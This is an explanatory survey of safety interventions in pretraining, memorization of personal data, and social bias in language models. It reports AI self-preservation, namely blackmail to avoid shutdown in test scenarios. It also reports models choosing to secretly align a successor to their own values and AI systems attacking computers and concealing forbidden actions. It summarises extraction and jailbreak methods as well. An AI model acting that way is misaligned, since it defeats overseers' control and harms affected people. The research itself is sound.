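Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suspected that filtering toxic text out of the training data makes a model harder to repair afterwards. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and varied the 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the data.

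Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so concepts have to share directions. They measured how much concept $i$ shares with others by its entanglement:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i}\,\lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction that represents concept $i$, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others. A value near 1 means it almost coincides with another concept's direction, so suppressing one concept also disturbs the other. In a tiny model with twelve patterns and four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, it may therefore be hard to suppress without side effects.

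They then tried to make the larger models less toxic. One method, steering, shifts some of the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it writes. The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the prediction error on ordinary web text shows how much each treatment damaged the model.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Error, clean data | Error, 10% 4chan |
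|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training to prefer better answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. Even with weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it suffered much less damage. Steering helped less when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data.

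The advantage was less clear on a second set of prompts, where medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave nearly the same toxicity (14.3 and 13.3) and did nearly the same damage. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. Out of 200 requests, the search succeeded on 38.5% with the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% with the strongly steered clean model, a difference that could be due to chance.

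The best results also depend on who runs the model, because steering is applied while the model generates text. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave steering off, and they would then have the more toxic of the two models. Adding toxic data therefore makes more sense for a closed model than for an open one.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied compliance with harmful requests in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and compared deleting the harmful ones with several ways of using them.

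They had a language model rewrite documents that scored 1 to 3 so that the text explained the harm. A web page showing a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what happened and why people did it. They turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into short lessons on ethics. In another version, they inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful text, so the model learned to expect the marker near such text. When the model writes, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and, at each step, drops the half most likely to lead to the marker.

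All the models received the same post-training, including practice at refusing, and afterwards nearly all of them refused almost every harmful request. Differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The model pretrained on unaltered data then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one pretrained only on the safest documents complied with 43.8%. Adding the rewritten documents lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the ethics lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Adding warning markers and SafeBeam as well lowered it to about 8%.

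Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. However, the five-point rise from filtering is small compared with the gains from the added text. The new models may also have made some of those gains simply by imitating Llama 3.1, which did the rewriting and had already been through safety training. They were trained on billions of tokens of its writing.

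A model that learned the warning marker only during fine-tuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, nearly four times the rate for a model that had learned it in pretraining. This result fits the wrapper account of fine-tuning.

### The knowledge-propensity hypothesis

O'Brien and colleagues had found that filtering biology papers worked well, so they retested two of Maini's finished models, one standard and one filtered. They gave each model 250 harmful requests under several kinds of attack. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Circuit breaking protected both models well, although fine-tuning had quickly undone it in the biology experiments.

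Maini's and Li's groups both suggested that a model needs to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. This can't be true of every harm, since knowing less made O'Brien's filtered models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues therefore proposed that it is true only of propensities, which don't depend on exact facts. A model could produce an insult or an offer to help with a fraud from ordinary text in which people are rude to each other or do as they are asked. But a model can learn to refuse without understanding the subject, as Rathi and Radford's token-removal model did with medicine.

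The hypothesis combines two differences between knowledge and propensities, that knowledge is more precise and that it comes from fewer documents. Virology has both features and toxicity has neither, so comparing them can't show which feature makes filtering work. A better test would be to filter for a propensity that a model learns mostly from documents the filter can find.

### What pretraining text says about AI

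How a model behaves when told it is an AI may be a propensity of this kind. Much of the writing about AI is in science fiction, news reports and safety research, and a word list can find a good deal of it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this text affects behavior. The team, which included O'Brien, used the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as the starting point for its comparison.

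They trained a second model without most text about AI or hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. For two more models, they kept all the original data and added about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

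The team then gave each model questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any post-training. The team had written the synthetic documents to match the situations in the first set of questions, and had written none for the second.

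| Pretraining data | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so the unfiltered model had only a weak preference for the safe action. The documents about badly behaved AI removed that preference on the first set. These results are poor evidence that web text gives a model harmful goals. But the documents about well-behaved AI clearly gave the model a strong preference for the safe action, which carried over to the second set.

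Filtering also lowered the rate by 14 and 18 percentage points, which a strict version of O'Brien's hypothesis would not predict. This suggests that filtering can reduce a propensity if the relevant text is concentrated in documents that a filter can identify. The evidence is thin because the team trained only one model on each version of the data, and because choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting as an agent.

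Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and doing both was no better than adding examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that the added documents often show an AI considering the harmful action and then rejecting it. The filtered model's training data contained hardly any examples of AI systems in such situations. The added documents also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the team added them.

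The effect also lasted through post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on good answers and training on preferred ones. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered one. This resembles Li's result with 4chan, where more exposure to bad behavior made that behavior easier to correct later. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use heavily.

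### Early or late in pretraining

Rathi and Radford found that a filter meant to keep knowledge out of a model has to start early in training. But a developer who wants to change the model's behavior may be able to start later.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, which took about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding them throughout. After post-training, this model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such examples throughout. A developer could therefore try several sets of documents on an existing pretrained model without repeating the main run.

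In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied when to introduce Maini's rewritten documents, refusals and warning markers. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Some models received the altered text from the start. Others received only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training and then received the altered text. A final group received only safe text throughout.

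The models trained only on safe text were the least safe after pretraining. With ordinary text generation, models given the altered text after 20% or 60% of training complied with the fewest harmful requests. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 20% gave the best results. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language and the world before it can learn much from text about safety.

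SafeBeam usually worked best when the model saw the warning marker from the start of training. This makes sense because SafeBeam relies on the model's predictions of the marker, which should improve with more training. Simple classifiers also separated safe from harmful text most easily using the activations of models trained this way. But models that first saw the marker 20% or 60% of the way through training were more resistant to automated searches for prompts that would defeat SafeBeam.

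The models that started earlier also read more of the altered text, so the experiment doesn't separate timing from quantity. Quantity alone can't explain the results, because the models that read the most were not always the safest. There seems to be no single best starting point, so a developer would have to choose one based on how people will use the model.

### Steering during fine-tuning or afterwards

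Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that the good examples they added to pretraining did not prevent this.

Runjin Chen and colleagues compared two ways of dealing with such changes in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They first found a direction in the model's activations for a trait, such as malice, flattery or making up facts. To do this, they prompted the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and took the difference between its average activations in the two cases. If $h$ stands for the activations at some layer, $v$ for the trait's direction and $\alpha$ for the strength of the steering, the two methods are

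$$\text{during fine-tuning: } h \leftarrow h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{afterwards: } h \leftarrow h - \alpha v$$

The first method, counterintuitively, pushes the model toward the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. If the steering already supplies the malice that would help the model imitate malicious examples, training needs to build less of it into the weights. The researchers remove the steering when fine-tuning ends, which removes most of the malice. The second method is ordinary steering, which pushes the finished model away from the trait whenever it generates text.

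Steering the model during fine-tuning and steering it afterwards both reduced the unwanted traits. Steering it afterwards tended to lower its score on MMLU, a broad exam, whereas steering during fine-tuning preserved more of its general ability. Steering during fine-tuning also changes the weights, so users of an open model can't simply switch off the effect.

Chen and colleagues also used the trait directions to predict which training examples would change a model's character, and they found some that a language model filter had missed. Developers can therefore judge data by its likely effect on the model as well as by its wording. They still have to name the trait in advance. The experiments covered only fine-tuning on small datasets, so they don't show that the method would work across a whole pretraining run.

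### When alignment training carries over

Developers mostly shape a model's character in post-training, which can't cover every situation the model will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the result of one such gap in Anthropic's training. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training had been ordinary chat, but in these scenarios they were acting as agents with tools such as email.

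The researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave in dramatic stories. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a model on stories about well-behaved AI reduced its misbehavior, although the stories were not about blackmail. This result agrees with Tice's and comes from much more capable models.

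Researchers first tried the most direct repair, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those it would be tested on. The average rate of misbehavior across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text.

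A very different dataset reached the same level with 3 million tokens, about 1/28 as many. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model does not face the dilemma itself. The result depended on the quality of the answers. Without having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehavior stayed at 19%.

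The advice dataset also improved behavior more on a broader automated audit. Direct training can hide this kind of difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. A developer who trains on the test may therefore lose the ability to detect a remaining problem. Similarly, feedback training can stop openly racist answers without removing a prejudice against speakers of some dialects.

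Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories and documents about the constitution, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment with smaller models, the benefit of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning was meant to make the models harmless, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit would survive long training on programming tasks that reward cheating. The researchers say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in that setting.

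AI systems can now find repairs like these. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to correct ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on one chip. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had public tests, so the agents knew what to correct. Anthropic adds that nobody checked whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

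Results from models in use are less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer Claude models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell from their answers whether training has changed how they decide what to do. Lindsey's team therefore now puts more of its effort into examining the models' activations directly.

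## Measurements of memorized personal data

It is easier to test whether a model has memorized a phone number than whether it has good character, because testers can compare its output with the real number. Researchers still disagree about how much personal data models memorize, partly because they measure it in different ways.

### Three ways to measure memorization

The most common method is an extraction test. Researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly. In other extraction tests, they use unrelated prompts and search the output for matches with the training data, which is closer to what someone without access to that data could do.

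Membership inference tests only whether a given text was in the training data. Models usually predict text better if they have trained on it, so an attacker can look for unusually low prediction errors. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the chance that the attack rates a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

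With ordinary web text, it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it appeared often or because it is simple. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting their own records. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with extra passages inserted. These included invented biographies with details such as a birthday, an email address and a random identification code. The team chose at random how many times to insert each passage, from 0 to 256.

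### What testers have extracted

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, found 604 memorized passages in the output of GPT-2. Thirty-two of the passages contained contact information such as phone numbers. Some contained random strings of characters that had appeared in only one training document.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data, including personal details of dozens of people. They asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It usually did so for a while and then produced other text, some of it copied from the training data. Post-training had turned the model into a chatbot without removing what it had memorized. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*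 (2024), a thesis that discusses the attack, reports that it drew out training data 150 times as often as normal use did.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested whether Pythia, a family of open models, would reproduce 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) from its training data. They gave the models up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses but under 5% of the phone numbers.

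Some of these successes may have been guesses. If a page names Maria Lopez and her employer, a model can often work out her email address without having memorized it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, therefore measured how much of each answer the prompt already contained:

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s, p)}{|s|}$$

Here $s$ is the personal detail, $|s|$ is its length, $p$ is the prompt, and $\mathrm{LCS}$ is the length of the longest string of characters they share. The researchers tested models in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. $c$ averaged 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the rest. When they counted only cases with a low $c$, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers came just after a nearly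 identical one, such as a fax number.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the risk. Their conclusion is convincing for email addresses in a standard format, which a model could guess. But a model may also have memorized details it could have guessed, so excluding them can undercount memorization. GPT-2 could hardly have guessed the random strings.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose a more general check. They compare a training text with $N$ similar texts that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training, and calculate

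$$\hat p = \frac{1 + k}{N + 1}$$

where $k$ is the number of unseen texts that the model is at least as likely to reproduce. If there are 99 unseen texts and none scores as high as the training text, $\hat p$ is 0.01, which is good evidence of memorization. Olmo 2 32B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on and for 1.84% of those it had not. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore ordinary prediction. Many personal details are about this short, so tests on them need the same comparison.

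A model may also reveal much less in ordinary use than under attack. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested Olmo 3 32B and two smaller open models. When the prompt was the start of a training document, between 14 and 52 of every 10,000 outputs were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, at most 3 were. With no prompt, the models often copied as much as they did under attack, but most of it was licenses, code and templates.

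Newer models may memorize less. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, Google, 2025) found memorized text in all of Google's ordinary Gemma models, but less in the more recent ones. These tests covered text of every kind. Counting memorized personal details in the leading commercial models is much harder for outsiders, because the companies don't publish their training data.

### Copies, dilution and timing

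Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that repetition strongly increases memorization. They recommended removing duplicates before training, as did Kandpal and colleagues. The Hubble models show the effect of repetition under controlled conditions. The table gives the AUC of the best of four membership inference attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in the training data | Invented biographies | Passages from little-known books |
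|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of each biography, which deduplication would miss. The models still learned the personal details. When there were many versions, an attacker who knew only a person's name could extract more of these details from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on them than from one trained on exact copies.

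With the same inserted passages, the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model memorized less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. This seems to conflict with Souly's finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus. One likely reason is that Souly trained larger models on larger corpora, and larger Hubble models needed fewer copies to memorize a passage. But Souly found a similar result in fine-tuning experiments that changed only the amount of clean data, so backdoors may also be less sensitive than biographies to dilution by clean data.

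Memorization also depended on when the inserted passages appeared in training. The finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized passages that appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorized those that appeared only in the last quarter more than those spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend putting sensitive data early. A developer who can identify sensitive text well enough to move it could usually delete it instead, so this advice is most useful for text worth keeping, such as court judgments.

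Later training may also hide details without erasing them. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught small open models email addresses from a public archive of messages from the failed energy company Enron. After further training on Wikipedia text, the models recalled fewer of the addresses. To attack a model, the researchers had it guess addresses and fine-tuned it on the guesses it rated most likely, without supplying any real ones. This raised the share of target addresses it got right by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, the share rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had once learned the addresses, while the same fine-tuning produced no improvement in a model that had never seen them. The attack worked much less well when the link between name and address was random. It also recovered much less after unlearning with NPO, so deliberate unlearning gave better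 protection than ordinary forgetting.

### Scrubbing personal details

Developers can also search the training data for personal details and delete or mask them. Running a language model over a whole pretraining corpus is too slow, so they mostly rely on patterns, such as ten digits arranged like a phone number. Subramani and colleagues wrote improved patterns, ran them on Pythia's training data and checked a sample of the matches by hand. They estimate that about 77% of the 16.4 million matches for email addresses were real, but only 22% of the 1.3 million for ordinary US phone numbers. The number 2147483647, which is common in computer code, can cause a false match because it begins with a Dallas area code.

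These figures measure precision. The team did not measure recall, so it is unclear how many real details the patterns missed. Such patterns also can't recognize a medical history told in ordinary sentences. Luo and colleagues cite Lukas and colleagues (2023), who found that models still leaked personal data after scrubbing.

Scrubbing also leaves clues that a model can use to identify somebody. Wei and colleagues added invented chats between people with random usernames to the training data, then gave the model a description of one person and ten usernames to choose from. In the best case, with 64 copies of each chat, the model chose correctly 34% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

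### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any record can influence the model, so developers don't have to find the personal data first. VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters and was the largest open-weight model trained this way from the start when Google released it. At each training step, the team capped the influence of every sequence of text and added random noise:

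$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \sigma C z\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the weight change computed from sequence $i$, $C$ is the cap on its size, $B$ is the number of sequences in the batch, $z$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets the noise's strength. With about 518,000 sequences in a batch, the noise can obscure a detail found in only one while preserving patterns that thousands share.

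The guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Apart from the tiny allowance $\delta$, one sequence can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. The guarantee treats each copy of a document as a separate record, and the training data could include up to seven copies. For seven copies of a document containing a person's data, the factor is $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, which gives that person little protection.

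In practice, the model did much better than that bound. The team tested about a million training passages and found no memorization, even when they counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10% as matches.

VaultGemma performed much worse than an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. It answered 11.2% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary model. On a set of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8% and the ordinary model scored 71.3%. The team judges that VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Some loss of factual knowledge is probably unavoidable, because the training method treats a rare fact about a medieval battle the same way as a rare fact about a private person.

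Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less compute than using it throughout training, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. The model may already have memorized personal details during pretraining.

### Removing a person from a finished model

Two popular benchmarks test whether unlearning can remove particular texts. TOFU, from 2024, uses invented biographies, and MUSE uses news articles and text about Harry Potter. Both fine-tune the model on these texts before unlearning. Deeb and Roger's experiments with invented birthdays suggest that this fine-tuning makes the texts unrealistically easy to remove.

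Wei and colleagues ran a harder test on biographies and book passages that each appeared 256 times in the pretraining data of their largest model. They tried to use three unlearning methods, including RMU and circuit breaking, to remove half of these texts and keep the other half. No method reduced the model's knowledge of the first half to that of a model never trained on it while preserving the second half. All three also damaged the model's knowledge of the texts it was supposed to keep, and the general pattern was the same when the researchers used those texts as the retain set. Existing methods can therefore weaken a model's memory of a whole kind of text, but they are poor at removing one person's record without damaging other people's.

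Developers can also leave the model as it is and block any output that copies training text exactly. Ippolito and colleagues warned in 2023 that this gives a false sense of privacy, because a model can reveal the same content in different words. This is especially serious for personal data, since revealing a home address is just as harmful with "St." in place of "Street".

Broader safeguards in commercial products have also failed. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked four commercial models in August and September 2025 to continue well-known books word for word. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied and reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first but reproduced nearly the whole book after the researchers tried 258 randomly altered versions of the instruction.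 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took 5,179 versions and stopped after the first chapter. For most of the other books, the researchers extracted 10% or less. The web probably contains many copies of famous novels, so these results are weak evidence of how easily someone could extract a phone number.

### The onion effect

Removing the records most at risk can expose others. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, using a standard set of 50,000 small photographs. After they removed the 5,000 images whose presence in the training data was easiest to detect and retrained the image classifier, other images became easier to detect.

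The attack was set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images from outside the training data. At that setting, it detected 0.1% of the other 45,000 images before the removal and 0.6% afterwards, probably because an unusual image stands out less when the training data contains others like it. For ten of the newly exposed images, removing just the 25 most influential neighbors of each accounted for over half of the increase.

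Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the same effect in language models. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on text containing email addresses, each appearing once. They extracted as many addresses as they could with 25,000 prompts, removed those from the data, and fine-tuned the original model again. The same prompts then produced addresses they had not produced before. The prompts stopped producing new addresses only after four rounds. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed others. Retraining without removing anything exposed fewer, so chance does not explain the result. The newly exposed addresses were ones the first model had nearly memorized.

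Adding personal data also increased the risk. The researchers extracted 57 addresses from a model trained on half of the addresses and 283 from a model trained on all of them. Some of the extra addresses belonged to people whose data was also in the smaller set. Later training could also expose an address that the model had seen but not memorized, usually because the new text contained similar names.

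For prevention, these results favor removing a whole category of data, such as all email addresses, over removing only the records that leaked from an earlier model. Developers who remove only selected records need to test the retrained model again.

Exact unlearning, including SISA, would not solve the problem because it would expose other people's data just as retraining does. Borkar and colleagues leave open whether approximate unlearning does the same. Carlini and colleagues point out that someone could exploit the effect by requesting deletions chosen to expose a particular person. Differential privacy avoids this danger because it limits each record's influence regardless of what else is in the dataset.

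### When the request comes after training

A person may ask a company to delete their data long after it has trained its model. Someone might publish a work address willingly and years later need to hide it from a stalker. The developer could not have anticipated this when filtering the training data, because nothing was wrong with the page at the time. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a request may concern a model that took months to train.

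The developer can leave the record out of the next model's training data, block the address in the current model's output, and try to remove it from the current model through unlearning. Blocking is the fastest, but it works only for a closed model.

The person would have difficulty checking the result. If the address appeared only once in the training data, membership inference would do little better than guessing, both before and after the deletion. The address may also be hard to extract, but Carlini and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the developer has nothing to delete, because a record that no attack can detect today may become exposed once other people's records are removed.

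## Measurements of social bias before and after correction

Social bias usually can't be traced to a specific training record that a developer could remove. Researchers measure it in two ways. One is to test a model's associations, such as whether it assigns a higher probability to "she" than to "he" before "is a nurse". The other is to test its results in a task, such as whether a program that reads biographies correctly identifies male surgeons as surgeons more often than female ones. The two measurements can disagree, and a correction can change one while barely affecting the other.

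### Gender in word embeddings

The best-known early example of a repair that hid bias comes from word embeddings, which language software relied on before today's chatbots. An embedding gives each word a vector (a list of numbers), and words used in similar ways get similar vectors. One embedding trained on news articles completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

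Researchers measured the gender bias of a word $w$ by how far its vector points in the direction from "she" to "he":

$$b(w) = \vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she})$$

In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed removing this component from the vectors of all words except those gendered by definition, such as "queen". In 2018 Zhao and colleagues instead changed the training to put most of the gender information in one number of each vector, so that users could drop that number. Both methods greatly reduced bias by the measure above.

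Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the gender bias information remained after correction. They took the 500 words most biased toward men and the 500 most biased toward women, and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two groups by similarity alone. After Bolukbasi's correction, the groups still matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before. For Zhao's method, the figure was 85.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary training. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words could also predict the gender bias of 4,000 others, with 89% accuracy after Bolukbasi's correction and 97% after Zhao's method.

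The corrections moved "nurse" away from "she" but left it close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A hiring program could still learn to prefer words typical of men's résumés. Zhao's method worked during training, but acting earlier did not help in this case because the method relied on the same narrow measure of bias as Bolukbasi's.

### Judgments about dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar gap in language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and a standard English translation of each. They gave a model one version or the other and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. They also ran the test with unpaired tweets. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

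The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than the views about African Americans recorded in any of a series of surveys going back to 1933. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the text was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. An employer might well use a model to screen applicants' writing, although no court decides cases this way. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects and text with errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

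Researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, to see whether that training reduces bias. They scored each model's strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When the prompt only quoted African American English, the averages did not differ significantly (−1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5).

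This comparison rests on one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways too. One plausible reason for the result, which Hofmann and colleagues point out, is that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also cites evidence that reward models, which stand in for human raters during this training, often give higher scores to standard English, so feedback training could even reinforce the prejudice.

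### Retests on newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in early 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each in both dialects. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers when the text was in African American English.

| Question | Change (percentage points) | Models that changed in this direction |
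|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

Informal spellings such as "gon'" may explain some of the drop in professional tone, but they are a poor reason to call a speaker unintelligent.

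By contrast, when biographies differed only in the person's name, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3 percentage points on average. Yet 18 of the 19 rated them as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the bias that auditors look for most often. This is an inference, since Törnberg did not compare the models before and after post-training. The numbers may also be out of date, because companies have since released stronger models. While *Dialect vs Demographics* and Törnberg examine how models judge text, *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar in text that models write. That text still contained stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing but expressed them in a very positive tone.

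Testing one text at a time may understate the problem. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate Hofmann's paired tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They used two measures:

$$d = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert \Delta_i \rvert$$

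Here $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two ratings in pair $i$, $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average difference, $s_\Delta$ is its standard deviation and $N$ is the number of pairs. The researchers also rescaled the gap. If a model rated half of the dialect tweets one point too high and the other half one point too low, $d$ would be zero even though the model had treated every pair unequally. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern when it rated the tweets separately, with mostly small values of $d$ but the largest gaps of the three models.

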